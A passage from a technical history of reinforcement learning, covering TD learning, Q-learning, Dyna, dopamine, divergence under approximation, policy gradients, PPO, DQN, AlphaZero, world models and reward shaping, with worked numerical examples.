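The first result is possible, even though TD(1) gives the smallest possible error on the walks in the training set, because a good fit to ten walks does not guarantee a good prediction of the next one. Suppose a player has reached the bad position in ten games and won one of them, and then plays the lucky game with the new position. After repeated training on all eleven games, TD(1) gives the bad position a value of 2/11 and the new one a value of 1, which matches the data exactly. TD(0) gives both 2/11. Sutton proved that TD(0)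 converges to the predictions obtained by estimating the transition probabilities from the data and solving the Bellman equation.

TD(0) did less well in the second experiment because it passes information back slowly. If a walk goes through D, E and F to G, TD(0) changes only the prediction for F on the first pass, since the predictions for D, E and F all start at 0.5. A larger $\lambda$ also changes the predictions for D and E.

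The experiment is small, and the random walk satisfies the Markov assumption, which favours bootstrapping. Sutton also proved that the expected predictions of TD(0) converge to the correct ones in problems of this kind if the step size is small enough. According to Sutton, nobody had proved this for any TD method before. The theorem covers only prediction under a fixed policy.

### Q-learning

An agent with a critic still needs either a model or a separate actor to choose its actions. In a Cambridge doctoral thesis of 1989, Christopher Watkins removed the need for both by learning Q-values directly. After taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the agent changes one entry in its table:

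$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\Big[r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_b Q(s_{t+1},b) - Q(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The first two terms in the brackets are the target. The maximum comes from the Bellman equation for the best achievable values, so the target is calculated as if the agent will take the best next action, even when it takes a different one. An agent can therefore act at random part of the time and still learn the values of the best policy.

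Suppose the owner of the machine has learned that $Q(\text{good}, \text{run}) = 14$, but has never repaired a worn machine and still has the initial estimate $Q(\text{worn}, \text{repair}) = 0$. The step size is 0.5. The owner now repairs a worn machine, receives −5, and finds it good. The target is $-5 + 0.5 \times 14 = 2$, so the new estimate is $0 + 0.5 \times (2 - 0) = 1$. A second repair would raise it to 1.5 and a third to 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. Q-learning includes what the repaired machine can earn, whereas a bandit rule would record only the −5. It doesn't require the owner to know the probability that a run wears the machine out.

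The result depends on what the agent has already learned. Suppose instead that all the estimates start at 0. The owner runs a good machine twice, which raises $Q(\text{good}, \text{run})$ to 5 and then 7.5, and the second run wears the machine out. The owner then tries a repair. The target is $-5 + 0.5 \times 7.5 = -1.25$, so the estimate for repairing falls to −0.625. The estimate for running a worn machine is still 0, so an owner who always picks the action with the highest estimate will never repair again. Once the machine next wears out, it will never earn anything again.

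### What convergence requires

Watkins showed that the estimates converge to the correct Q-values with probability one if the agent keeps a separate entry for every state and action, never stops trying every action in every state, and reduces its step sizes at a suitable rate. For the $n$th update of any given entry, the usual conditions on the step size $\alpha_n$ are

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \alpha_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \alpha_n^2 < \infty.$$

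The first condition lets an estimate move as far as necessary from a bad starting point, and the second makes random fluctuations die out. A constant step size fails the second condition. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and all the values already correct, the estimate for running a good machine would jump from 14 to either 15.5 or 12.5 after the next run.

Step sizes of $1/n$ meet both conditions but can make learning very slow. For example, a machine that never wears out and gives a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The table shows how long an estimate that starts at 0 takes to reach 50.

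| Step size | Updates needed | Meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ | nearly $10^{30}$ | yes |
| $1/n^{0.6}$ | about 4,300 | yes |
| 0.5 | 139 | no |

An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in the limit can still make almost no progress in practice, so a user may prefer a constant step size, even though the estimates then never quite settle.

The usual way to keep trying every action is to take the one with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one occasionally. In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) argue that the requirement is weak, since any method able to solve the problem would have to meet it. That is fair for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but the requirement is still hard to meet. In the factory with fifty machines and one repair crew, an owner making one decision a second would need at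 least 1.8 billion years to try each of the 51 actions once in every state. An agent controlling an aircraft would have to try actions that cause a crash.

### Dyna: learning from imagined steps

Q-learning uses each experience for a single update and then discards it, which is wasteful when real steps are expensive. Sutton's Dyna systems also use experience to learn a model, and then learn from the model's predictions as if they were real. After each action in the real environment, a Dyna system based on Q-learning does three things:

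1. It updates the Q-value of the action it has just taken.
2. It records in its model the reward and next state that followed.
3. It picks $k$ other states and actions, asks the model what would follow, and applies the same update to each.

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton first tested the idea on a six-by-nine maze, using an actor-critic version. The agent received a reward of 1 when it reached the goal, after which it returned to the start, and 0 otherwise. With $k = 100$, it was generally taking the shortest path by its fourth trip. With $k = 0$, ordinary trial and error, it took far longer because it learned only the last step before the goal on its first trip and about one more step on each later trip. The system with a model also learned only the last step on its first trip, but halfway through the second it had worked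 out a policy for much of the maze.

A learned model can become wrong, so Sutton tested the systems in mazes that changed partway through, with $k = 10$. In one experiment, the short path closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened. The systems based on Q-learning found the new route after about 800 more steps, while the actor-critic version received almost no reward from then on. In another, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps and the old path stayed open. Only one system found the shortcut. It added a bonus to the reward for each action, proportional to the square root of the number of steps since it last tried that action.

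Planning alone could not have revealed the shortcut, because the model still contained the wall. An agent can correct its model of a blocked path as soon as it walks into the obstacle, but nothing on the old route would have shown it that a better one existed. A designer has to choose the size of the bonus, as with the probing terms in approximations to dual control. Before the shortcut opened, the system with the bonus earned slightly less than the others, and Sutton expected it to do worse in any environment that never changed.

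### The case for learning control directly

In 1991 Sutton, Barto and Ronald Williams explained reinforcement learning to engineers at a control conference, and in 1992 they published their argument in a control engineering magazine. They began by distinguishing tracking a reference from optimising a total. The designer of a two-legged walking robot may not be able to specify how its limbs should move, but can set goals such as moving forward, staying upright and avoiding damage. Engineers had well-developed adaptive methods for tracking but few for optimal control, and almost all of those few were indirect, meaning that they worked through an estimated model.

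Sutton and colleagues compared indirect methods, which design a controller from a model, with Q-learning, which is direct. Their main claim was that the choice greatly affects the computation needed at each step for a general MDP, but matters little when the system is linear and the cost quadratic, because designing a controller from a model then takes little computation. In an MDP with 1,000 states and 10 actions, Q-learning compares ten numbers and changes one after each observation. An indirect controller that solved the problem again each time might need hundreds of sweeps of value iteration, and each sweep can take ten million multiplications.

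This advantage holds only over indirect methods that solve the whole problem at every step. An indirect controller can also plan a little at a time. Sutton and colleagues cite a method by Jalali and Ferguson that uses a model and updates only the current state, and they describe Dyna as a mixture of direct and indirect learning. The argument is also only about computation, not experience. In the maze, the systems that learned a model did more computing per step but needed many fewer real steps. For a chemical plant, where a step may take minutes and a bad action may spoil a batch, experience is likely to be scarcer than computation.

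They also conceded that engineers had neglected optimal control partly because tracking was easier to analyse and gave more reliable controllers in many applications. Q-learning with a table still suffers from the curse of dimensionality. Experiments that replaced the table with a neural network or another formula with adjustable parameters had succeeded, but nobody knew whether Q-learning was still guaranteed to converge, even when the estimates were just weighted sums of features.

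The guarantee for tables also did not address stability, the engineers' usual concern. It covers only the policy that the agent reaches in the limit and places no restriction on how the agent behaves before then.

### Dopamine and the TD error

Neuroscientists later observed brain activity that resembled the TD error. In experiments on monkeys during the late 1980s and the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in processing rewards. These neurons fired in a burst when the animal received an unexpected reward. Once the animal had learned that a signal, such as a light, came before the reward, the burst occurred at the signal instead of at the reward.

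In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the TD error behaves in the same way. Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment, a drop of juice worth 1 follows, and there is no discounting. The value before the light stays close to 0 because the animal cannot predict the light. Learning raises the value after the light from 0 to 1.

| Situation | Error at the light | Error at the time of the juice |
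|---|---|---|
| before learning | $0 + 0 - 0 = 0$ | $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$ |
| after learning | $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ | $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$ |
| after learning, juice withheld | $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ | $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$ |

The last row matches another of Schultz's findings. When an expected reward failed to arrive, the neurons fired less than usual at the moment it was due. A signal that depended only on rewards received could not explain this drop, because it would be the same whether or not the missing reward had been expected.

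The match is more impressive because Barto and colleagues had designed their critic to balance a pole, without knowing about these recordings. Barto wrote in 2019 that almost all researchers accepted that the bursts convey reward prediction errors, and that evidence supported the more specific idea that these are TD errors. Since one error can train both an actor and a critic, some neuroscientists have suggested that different parts of the brain play the two roles. Support for Klopf's theory is weaker. In a 2018 experiment, Vivek Athalye and colleagues triggered dopamine release in mice whenever a group of neurons produced a chosen pattern of activity, and the pattern became more frequent. Barto thinks this makes Klopf's idea more plausible, but the wider network could have produced the change, rather than a rule inside each cell.

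Later work has complicated the picture of a single error signal sent throughout the brain. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how large a reward must be before they respond to it as better than expected. This suggests that the neurons together represent a range of possible rewards, whereas the critic of 1983 learned a single average. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the TD account more directly. They measured dopamine release in mice in tests designed to distinguish between the theories, and argued that the results better fitted a rule that works backwards from a reward to its likely causes.

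## Approximation, policy gradients and games, 1992 to 2026

Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ positions, so no learner could fill in the table that Q-learning's convergence guarantee assumes. In the 1990s researchers increasingly replaced the table with a formula with far fewer adjustable weights than there are states.

### From a table to a fitted function

Let $V_w(s)$ be the estimate that a formula with weights $w$ gives for state $s$. After each step, the agent adjusts every weight in proportion to its effect on that estimate:

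$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\nabla_w V_w(s_t),$$

where $\delta_t$ is the TD error and the gradient $\nabla_w V_w$ lists how fast the estimate changes with each weight. If the formula is a weighted sum of features, like Samuel's scores for checkers positions, the gradient is the list of features.

One update now changes the estimates for many states. Suppose the owner of fifty machines estimates the factory's value as $w_0 - w_1 n$, where $n$ is the number of worn machines. A worse-than-expected result with 10 worn machines also lowers the estimate for 11, which the owner may never have seen. But the update also changes the target, $r_{t+1} + \gamma V_w(s_{t+1})$, which depends on the same weights, whereas the targets in supervised learning stay fixed.

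In 1992, Gerald Tesauro of IBM presented TD-Gammon, a program that used a neural network with one hidden layer to estimate the chances of winning from a backgammon position. It played against itself, chose the moves that led to the best estimates, and trained the network with TD($\lambda$). A version trained on 1.5 million games lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games.

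Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) recall a widespread belief that the method worked only in backgammon. The dice may have helped by forcing the program to explore and by making the value function smooth.

### How the estimates can diverge

Leemon Baird showed in 1995 that fitted values can grow without limit even in a tiny problem. A version with two states and one weight shows why. State A always leads to state B, and B leads back to itself. The estimated values are $w$ for A and $2w$ for B. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0, and $w = 0$ gives them exactly. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and let $w$ start at 1.

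- An update at A has the error $0.9 \times 2 - 1 = 0.8$, which raises $w$ to 1.08.
- An update at B has the error $0.9 \times 2w - 2w = -0.2w$. The gradient there is 2, so the update lowers $w$ by 4%, to about 1.037.

If the learner updates A and B equally often, $w$ grows by 3.7% a round and passes 1,300 after 200 rounds. This happens because raising the estimate for A also raises its target, the estimate for B.

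This can't happen if the data come from the policy that the learner is evaluating, because an agent that reaches B stays there, and the updates at B soon outweigh those at A. But it can happen if the data come from another policy that returns from B to A half the time. The learner ignores these returns because the policy it is evaluating never makes them, which leaves equal numbers of steps from A and from B.

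Divergence here requires approximation, bootstrapping and data from another policy together, a combination Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto later named the "deadly triad". With a separate entry for each state, the value of B would shrink to 0 and A's would follow. With actual returns as targets instead of the learner's own estimates, every target would be 0. Baird's own example has several outer states that all lead to a central one. It has enough weights to represent any values exactly, so the failure doesn't come from too crude a formula. Baird could also compute the average updates exactly, which rules out noise as the cause.

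### What theorists could prove

In 1997 John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that TD($\lambda$) converges if the estimate is a weighted sum of features and the data come from following the policy under evaluation. They measured errors by weighting each state by $d(s)$, the long-run fraction of time that the policy spends there:

$$\|V\|_d^2 = \sum_s d(s)\,V(s)^2.$$

Averaging values over the next state never increases this quantity, because the policy visits next states with the same frequencies $d$. Neither does finding the best fit among weighted sums of features. A sweep followed by a fit therefore shrinks errors by at least a factor of $\gamma$, as in value iteration. The argument fails with the wrong weights. In the two-state example with equal weights, averaging over next states increases the quantity by changing the values from $(w, 2w)$ to $(2w, 2w)$.

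Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also bounded the error of the result:

$$\|V_w - V^\pi\|_d \ \le\ \frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\ \min_{u}\|V_u - V^\pi\|_d.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, TD(0)'s error may be up to 100 times the smallest that the features allow, while TD(1)'s is no more than that smallest error. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a nonlinear formula for which TD learning diverges even with data from the policy being evaluated. Mnih and colleagues note that most researchers then concentrated on linear formulas, which had better convergence guarantees.

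Tsitsiklis and Dimitri Bertsekas had set out a wider theory in their 1996 book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*. Both came from control and optimisation, and they treated reinforcement learning as dynamic programming with two sources of error, the fitted values and the random samples. For the samples they used the theory of stochastic approximation, which studies noisy step-by-step corrections. For the fitted values they asked how far an error in evaluation could spread. If every evaluation in policy iteration is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ in every state, the policies eventually come within

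$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

of the best value. This is reassuring in that the errors do not build up forever, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is $180\varepsilon$. The policies may also keep switching within that range and never settle.

### Changing the policy directly

An agent can avoid depending on accurate values by adjusting its policy directly. Let $\pi_\theta$ be a policy with weights $\theta$, and $J(\theta)$ its expected return. The agent adjusts $\theta$ in the direction $\nabla J$, which increases $J$ fastest. Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992 estimates this direction without a model, even though changing the policy also changes which states the agent reaches.

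Call one complete run of states and actions $\tau$ and its return $R(\tau)$. The probability of the run is

$$P_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t).$$

Since $\nabla P_\theta = P_\theta \nabla \ln P_\theta$, the gradient of $J = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$ is an average over runs, which the agent can estimate by acting. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's probabilities drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$:

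$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The agent therefore needs to know only its own policy. It makes each action it took in a run more likely in proportion to the return, much as MENACE added beads after a win.

The estimate is unbiased but can be extremely noisy. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the return reduces the noise. In any state, its effect on the average is

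$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,b\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0,$$

as long as $b$ does not depend on the action. The same argument lets the agent ignore rewards that came before an action.

Suppose the owner of a worn machine repairs it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and otherwise runs it. At $\theta = 0$ the two choices are equally likely, and $\nabla \ln \pi$ is 0.5 for repairing and −0.5 for running. If the owner follows the best policy afterwards, the expected return is 2 for repairing and 1 for running. A fixed grant of 50 per step would raise both returns by 100 but shouldn't affect any decision.

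| Returns for repairing and running | Baseline | Estimate after repairing | Estimate after running | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 102 and 101 | 0 | 51 | −50.5 | 0.25 |
| 102 and 101 | 101.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the baseline, every sample has the correct sign. The owner would otherwise need tens of thousands of samples to see that the average of 51 and −50.5 is positive.

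The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton and colleagues published in 2000, connects this method to Q-values. Differentiating $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives one term for the change in the policy at $s$ and another for the change in the values of later states. That second term has the same form one step later, so expanding it repeatedly gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_s d_\gamma(s)\sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a),$$

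where $d_\gamma(s)$ is the discounted number of times the agent expects to visit $s$. No term contains the derivative of $d_\gamma$, even though it depends on the policy. A learned critic can supply $Q^\pi$, and the state's value makes a convenient baseline. The difference $A(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the advantage of an action. If the critic is accurate, the TD error equals the advantage on average, which explains why the actor of 1983 could learn from it.

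Policy gradients also suit continuous actions, such as motor torques, because the agent doesn't have to search for the action with the highest Q-value. But the method improves the policy gradually from its starting point, so it may stop at one that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. The linear quadratic regulator problem later became a test of how well the method works, because its best policy is known.

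### PPO's clipped objective

A policy gradient describes the effect of a small change, and only for data from the present policy. Taking a large step or reusing old data can make the policy much worse. John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a simple remedy in 2017, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises the average of

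$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" replaces a value outside the range with the nearest limit, and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2.

Suppose an action had probability 0.5 and an advantage of 2. Raising its probability increases the objective only until the probability reaches 0.6. If the advantage is −2, lowering the probability stops helping at 0.4. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. With $\rho = 1.5$ and $A = -2$, the clipped expression is −2.4 and the unclipped one is −3. PPO takes the minimum, −3, so the gradient still lowers the action's probability.

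PPO's clipping lets the agent make several passes through the same data. It does not strictly limit how far the policy moves, because updates for other states change the same weights and can push an action's probability past the clipping limit. PPO became a standard method for simulated robots and later for language models, for which variants such as GRPO followed.

### DQN: learning from the screen

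Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind returned to Q-values in 2013 with a much larger network, the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned Atari video games from the screen. It received the last four frames, because one frame does not show which way a ball is moving, and each frame was shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Two layers of image filters and a layer of 256 units fed one output for each possible action, of which each game had between 4 and 18. The team used the same network design and settings for all seven games. DQN beat earlier learning methods on six and a human expert on three.

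DQN stores its experiences and trains on random samples from the most recent million. This technique, experience replay, lets the agent reuse each step many times and avoids training on runs of very similar consecutive frames. It also dampens a feedback loop that Mnih and colleagues describe. If the best action is "left", the newest data come mostly from the left side of the screen. When the best action switches to "right", the data switch too, and the weights may oscillate or diverge.

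A version published in 2015 also used a target network, a copy of the weights $\theta^-$ that stays frozen between occasional updates. The loss for each stored step is

$$\Big(r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\Big)^2,$$

so, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the target doesn't shift with every step of training. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that this version beat earlier methods on 43 of 49 games. On more than half, it scored above 75% of a professional tester's level, on a scale where random play is 0%. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball destroyed bricks from behind. Performance deteriorated severely when the researchers switched off replay.

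Neither replay nor the target network removes the deadly triad. Replay requires one part of it, learning from other policies' data, because the stored steps come from earlier versions of the agent. In the two-state example, if the target network stays frozen until the fit is complete, $w$ still grows by 8% each time the copy is updated. DQN's success therefore shows that divergence can be avoided in practice on many games, but not under what conditions.

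Mnih and colleagues also changed the objective during training, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that they could use the same step size for all the games. They acknowledged that this could hurt the agent's scores, because it can't distinguish a large reward from a small one.

### AlphaZero: search and learning together

Board games have known rules, so a program can look ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, after training partly on human games. David Silver and colleagues introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go only by playing against itself.

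AlphaZero's network takes a position and gives a probability $P(s,a)$ for each move and a prediction $v$ of the result. Before each move, a tree search runs hundreds of simulations from the current position. Each one follows the moves with the largest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, $N$ counts visits and $c$ is a constant. On reaching a new position, the search asks the network for $v$ and adds it to the averages along the path.

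Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B only 0.1. After 100 simulations, A has 80 visits and an average of 0.1, while B has 20 visits and an average of 0.3. With $c = 1$ the scores are 0.17 for A and 0.35 for B, so the search tries B next. If B ends up with 560 of 800 visits, training moves the network's probability for B in that position towards 0.7 and $v$ towards the final result of the game.

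Search produces better moves than the network would choose alone, and training makes the network imitate them. The next search then starts from better guesses and can go deeper in the same time. This is a form of policy iteration, with search as the improvement step. Because $v$ is trained on final results rather than later estimates, AlphaZero also avoids bootstrapping, one part of the deadly triad.

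| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | 0 | 40 |

*Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero without exploiting the symmetries of the Go board. In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The chess result is less clear-cut than the score suggests, because Stockfish played with a fixed time of one minute per move, limited memory and no opening book. Stockfish's developers later added a neural network to its evaluation, which made it much stronger.

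### Bertsekas's account: lookahead as a Newton step

Bertsekas sees the same design in AlphaZero, TD-Gammon and model predictive control. Off-line training produces an approximate value function, and an on-line player looks a limited number of steps ahead and uses that function to evaluate the states it reaches. He emphasises that AlphaZero plays much worse when its network chooses moves instantly, without search. TD-Gammon also improved in 1996, when Tesauro added "rollout", which simulates many games from the current position and averages their scores.

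His explanation extends the Newton step for the Riccati equation to the Bellman equation in general. For each policy $\pi$, let $r_\pi$ be its expected rewards and $P_\pi$ its transition probabilities. The Bellman equation is then

$$V = T(V), \qquad T(V) = \max_\pi\,\big[r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi V\big].$$

Each policy $\pi$ defines a linear function of $V$, $r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi V$, and $T$ is the maximum of these functions. One-step lookahead from an estimate $\tilde V$ selects a policy whose function touches $T$ at $\tilde V$. The value of following that policy from then on solves $V = r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi V$. Newton's method likewise replaces a curve with its tangent and solves the resulting linear equation.

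The factory machine, with best values of 14 when good and 2 when worn, shows the effect.

| Estimates for good and worn | Steps of lookahead | Action when worn | Values the policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 0 | 1 | repair | 14 and 2 |
| 9 and 0 | 1 | run | 13.33 and 0 |
| 9 and 0 | 2 | repair | 14 and 2 |

With one step of lookahead, estimates that are wrong by 2 still give a perfect policy. If the estimates are too far off, the policy is no longer perfect, but a second step of lookahead corrects this. Bertsekas concludes that the first step must be calculated exactly, while later steps can be rougher because they only improve the starting point. He thinks that how well such a program plays depends mostly on the on-line step, and that off-line training is secondary.

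Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout*, tested this by adding an exact first step to existing chess engines. For every legal move, one engine predicts the opponent's reply and another evaluates the resulting position. The program plays the move with the best evaluation. A "fortified" version plays the evaluating engine's own choice whenever that engine rates it higher. The table gives scores over ten games against the same engine without the extra step, with that engine's replies predicted exactly.

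| Engine | Seconds | Basic version | Fortified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.5 | 7.5–2.5 | 8–2 |
| Stockfish | 2 | 5–5 | 5.5–4.5 |
| Stockfish | 5 | 5–5 | 5.5–4.5 |
| Komodo Dragon | 0.5 | 8.5–1.5 | 8–2 |
| Komodo Dragon | 2 | 6.5–3.5 | 8.5–1.5 |
| Komodo Dragon | 5 | 6.5–3.5 | 7.5–2.5 |

The program lost none of these games. When it could not predict the replies exactly, it still beat Stockfish 8–2 at half a second and tied 10–10 at five seconds. A simpler version without the predicted reply beat Stockfish by only 6.5–3.5 at half a second, which is consistent with the theory.

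These matches were short, and the new program had more computing power than its opponent. In a position with 30 legal moves, it consulted an engine about 60 times, while its opponent had only the resources the program used to evaluate one of those moves. Gundawar and colleagues argue that a slightly longer search can't explain the gains, because strong engines already look more than 20 moves ahead. However, they did not test this directly by playing against an engine given the same total computation.

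The analogy with control is also weaker in games. Because the opponent minimises what the program maximises, the Bellman equation contains both a maximum and a minimum. The Bellman operator $T$ is then no longer a maximum of linear functions, and Newton's method may fail to converge. Gundawar and colleagues avoid this by treating the opponent's predicted replies as part of the environment, which makes chess a one-player problem. If the real opponent plays better than predicted, the program may choose a disastrous move. Chess also has exact rules, whereas a controller's model of an aircraft is always somewhat wrong.

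Training is not always secondary to search. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached grandmaster strength in chess with a network of 270 million weights that rates each legal move without further search. Search still helped, since the network with a simple lookahead beat the network alone 7.5–2.5.

### Practising inside a learned model

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, learned its own model for planning in board games and Atari. Other systems follow Sutton's Dyna and use a learned model to train the policy, so the agent does not have to search when it acts. *World Models* (2026) describes this as moving the computation for planning into training.

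Minecraft became a common test because an experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond. DreamerV3, the system described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first to find diamonds from scratch without human data. All of its trained agents did so within 100 million steps.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, without practice in the real game. It used 2,541 hours of recorded human play to learn first to predict video from actions, then to imitate the players and predict rewards. Finally, it improved its policy by reinforcement learning on imagined sequences. A penalty for departing from the imitated policy kept it close to reasonable behaviour.

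Dreamer 4 got a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games and an iron pickaxe in 29%. A large vision-language model trained to imitate the same players made the pickaxe in 11%. In a separate test, a person playing inside the learned model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the learned model's memory covered only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed.

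A policy trained this way maximises predicted rewards in a predicted world, so both predictions matter. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate the two. For deterministic environments, they bound the gap between a policy's real and imagined returns by

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}.$$

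Here $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the largest one-step errors in reward and next state. The constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how sharply the next state, the reward and the policy's action can respond to small changes. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L_r = L_\pi = 1$, the bound multiplies the reward error by 10, and the next-state error by 64 if $L_f = 0.4$ or by 180 if $L_f = 0.5$. When $L_f$ is above about 0.56, the bound no longer applies because small errors can grow too much from step to step. The bound held in all 525 of their test cases but was typically about 65 times too large, so it is more useful for showing which errors matter than for predicting the size of the gap.

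They also show that random errors in the reward do little harm to REINFORCE if they average to zero. Such errors add noise to the gradient, which the agent can reduce by imagining more runs. But if the reward model systematically overestimates the reward for an action, the average gradient points towards that action however many runs the agent imagines.

### Learning the learning rule

People designed all the update rules described so far. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) regarded it as an open question whether a computer could discover alternatives to basic ideas such as value functions and TD learning. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) presented a learned update rule that matched or beat leading hand-designed ones on several benchmarks.

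In their system, DiscoRL, a second network replaces the formula for the loss. Many agents, each in its own environment, use this network to update their policies and predictions. The system then measures how well the agents perform and adjusts the network so that future agents learn better. The agents also make predictions whose meaning is not fixed in advance. After training, some of these turned out to signal upcoming large rewards, and others signalled how random the policy would soon become.

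A rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked in environments with quite different observations and actions, which is good evidence that it is not merely tuned to Atari. Adding more varied training environments produced a stronger rule, Disco103. These rules are neural networks, which are harder to analyse than equations, and no theorem like Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's shows when they will converge.

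Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, searched for learning rules written as human-readable code. They excluded actor-critic designs, TD errors and bootstrapping to find something new. The resulting algorithms were competitive with PPO and DQN on several standard control tasks.

All these searches scored a rule by the rewards its agents earned, mostly in environments that do not learn. A teammate that is also learning changes the problem with every update. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) pairs Disco103 with an adapting partner and compares it with a human-designed version of PPO for teams.

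## What a reward can express, and how to write one, 1964 to 2026

The methods described so far take the reward as given. That is reasonable for backgammon or Atari, where the game supplies a score. For a factory or a robot, someone has to write the reward, and the agent then maximises whatever that person wrote.

### Paying for progress

An agent rewarded only for success may never receive a reward. If it pushes a bicycle's pedals and handlebars at random, it will almost never reach a point a kilometre away, so it gets nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for partial progress. Researchers call this reward shaping.

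Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal, it learned to ride in circles. Riding away carried no penalty, so the agent could earn the same reward again on every lap. At a reward of 1 per metre gained, a circle 40 metres across earns about 40 per lap.

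The reward for the factory machine can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a manager adds a bonus of 20 for each repair to encourage maintenance, so that the reward for a repair is 15 instead of −5. Repairing a good machine at every step is now worth $15/(1-0.5) = 30$, while running it once and then repairing it forever is worth only 25. With any bonus above 15, the best policy is never to run the machine, which is worth −10 under the original rewards.

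The manager could pay the bonus only for repairing a worn machine. The owner would then go back to running good machines and repairing worn ones, but the values would be 22 for a good machine and 26 for a worn one. If the owner could also run a machine so hard that it earned 10 and always wore out, the bonus would make this the best choice. Under the original rewards, it would be worth 11, compared with 14 for running the machine normally.

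### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward. They found a form that is always safe. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over a whole run, the positive part of each step's bonus cancels the negative part of the next one:

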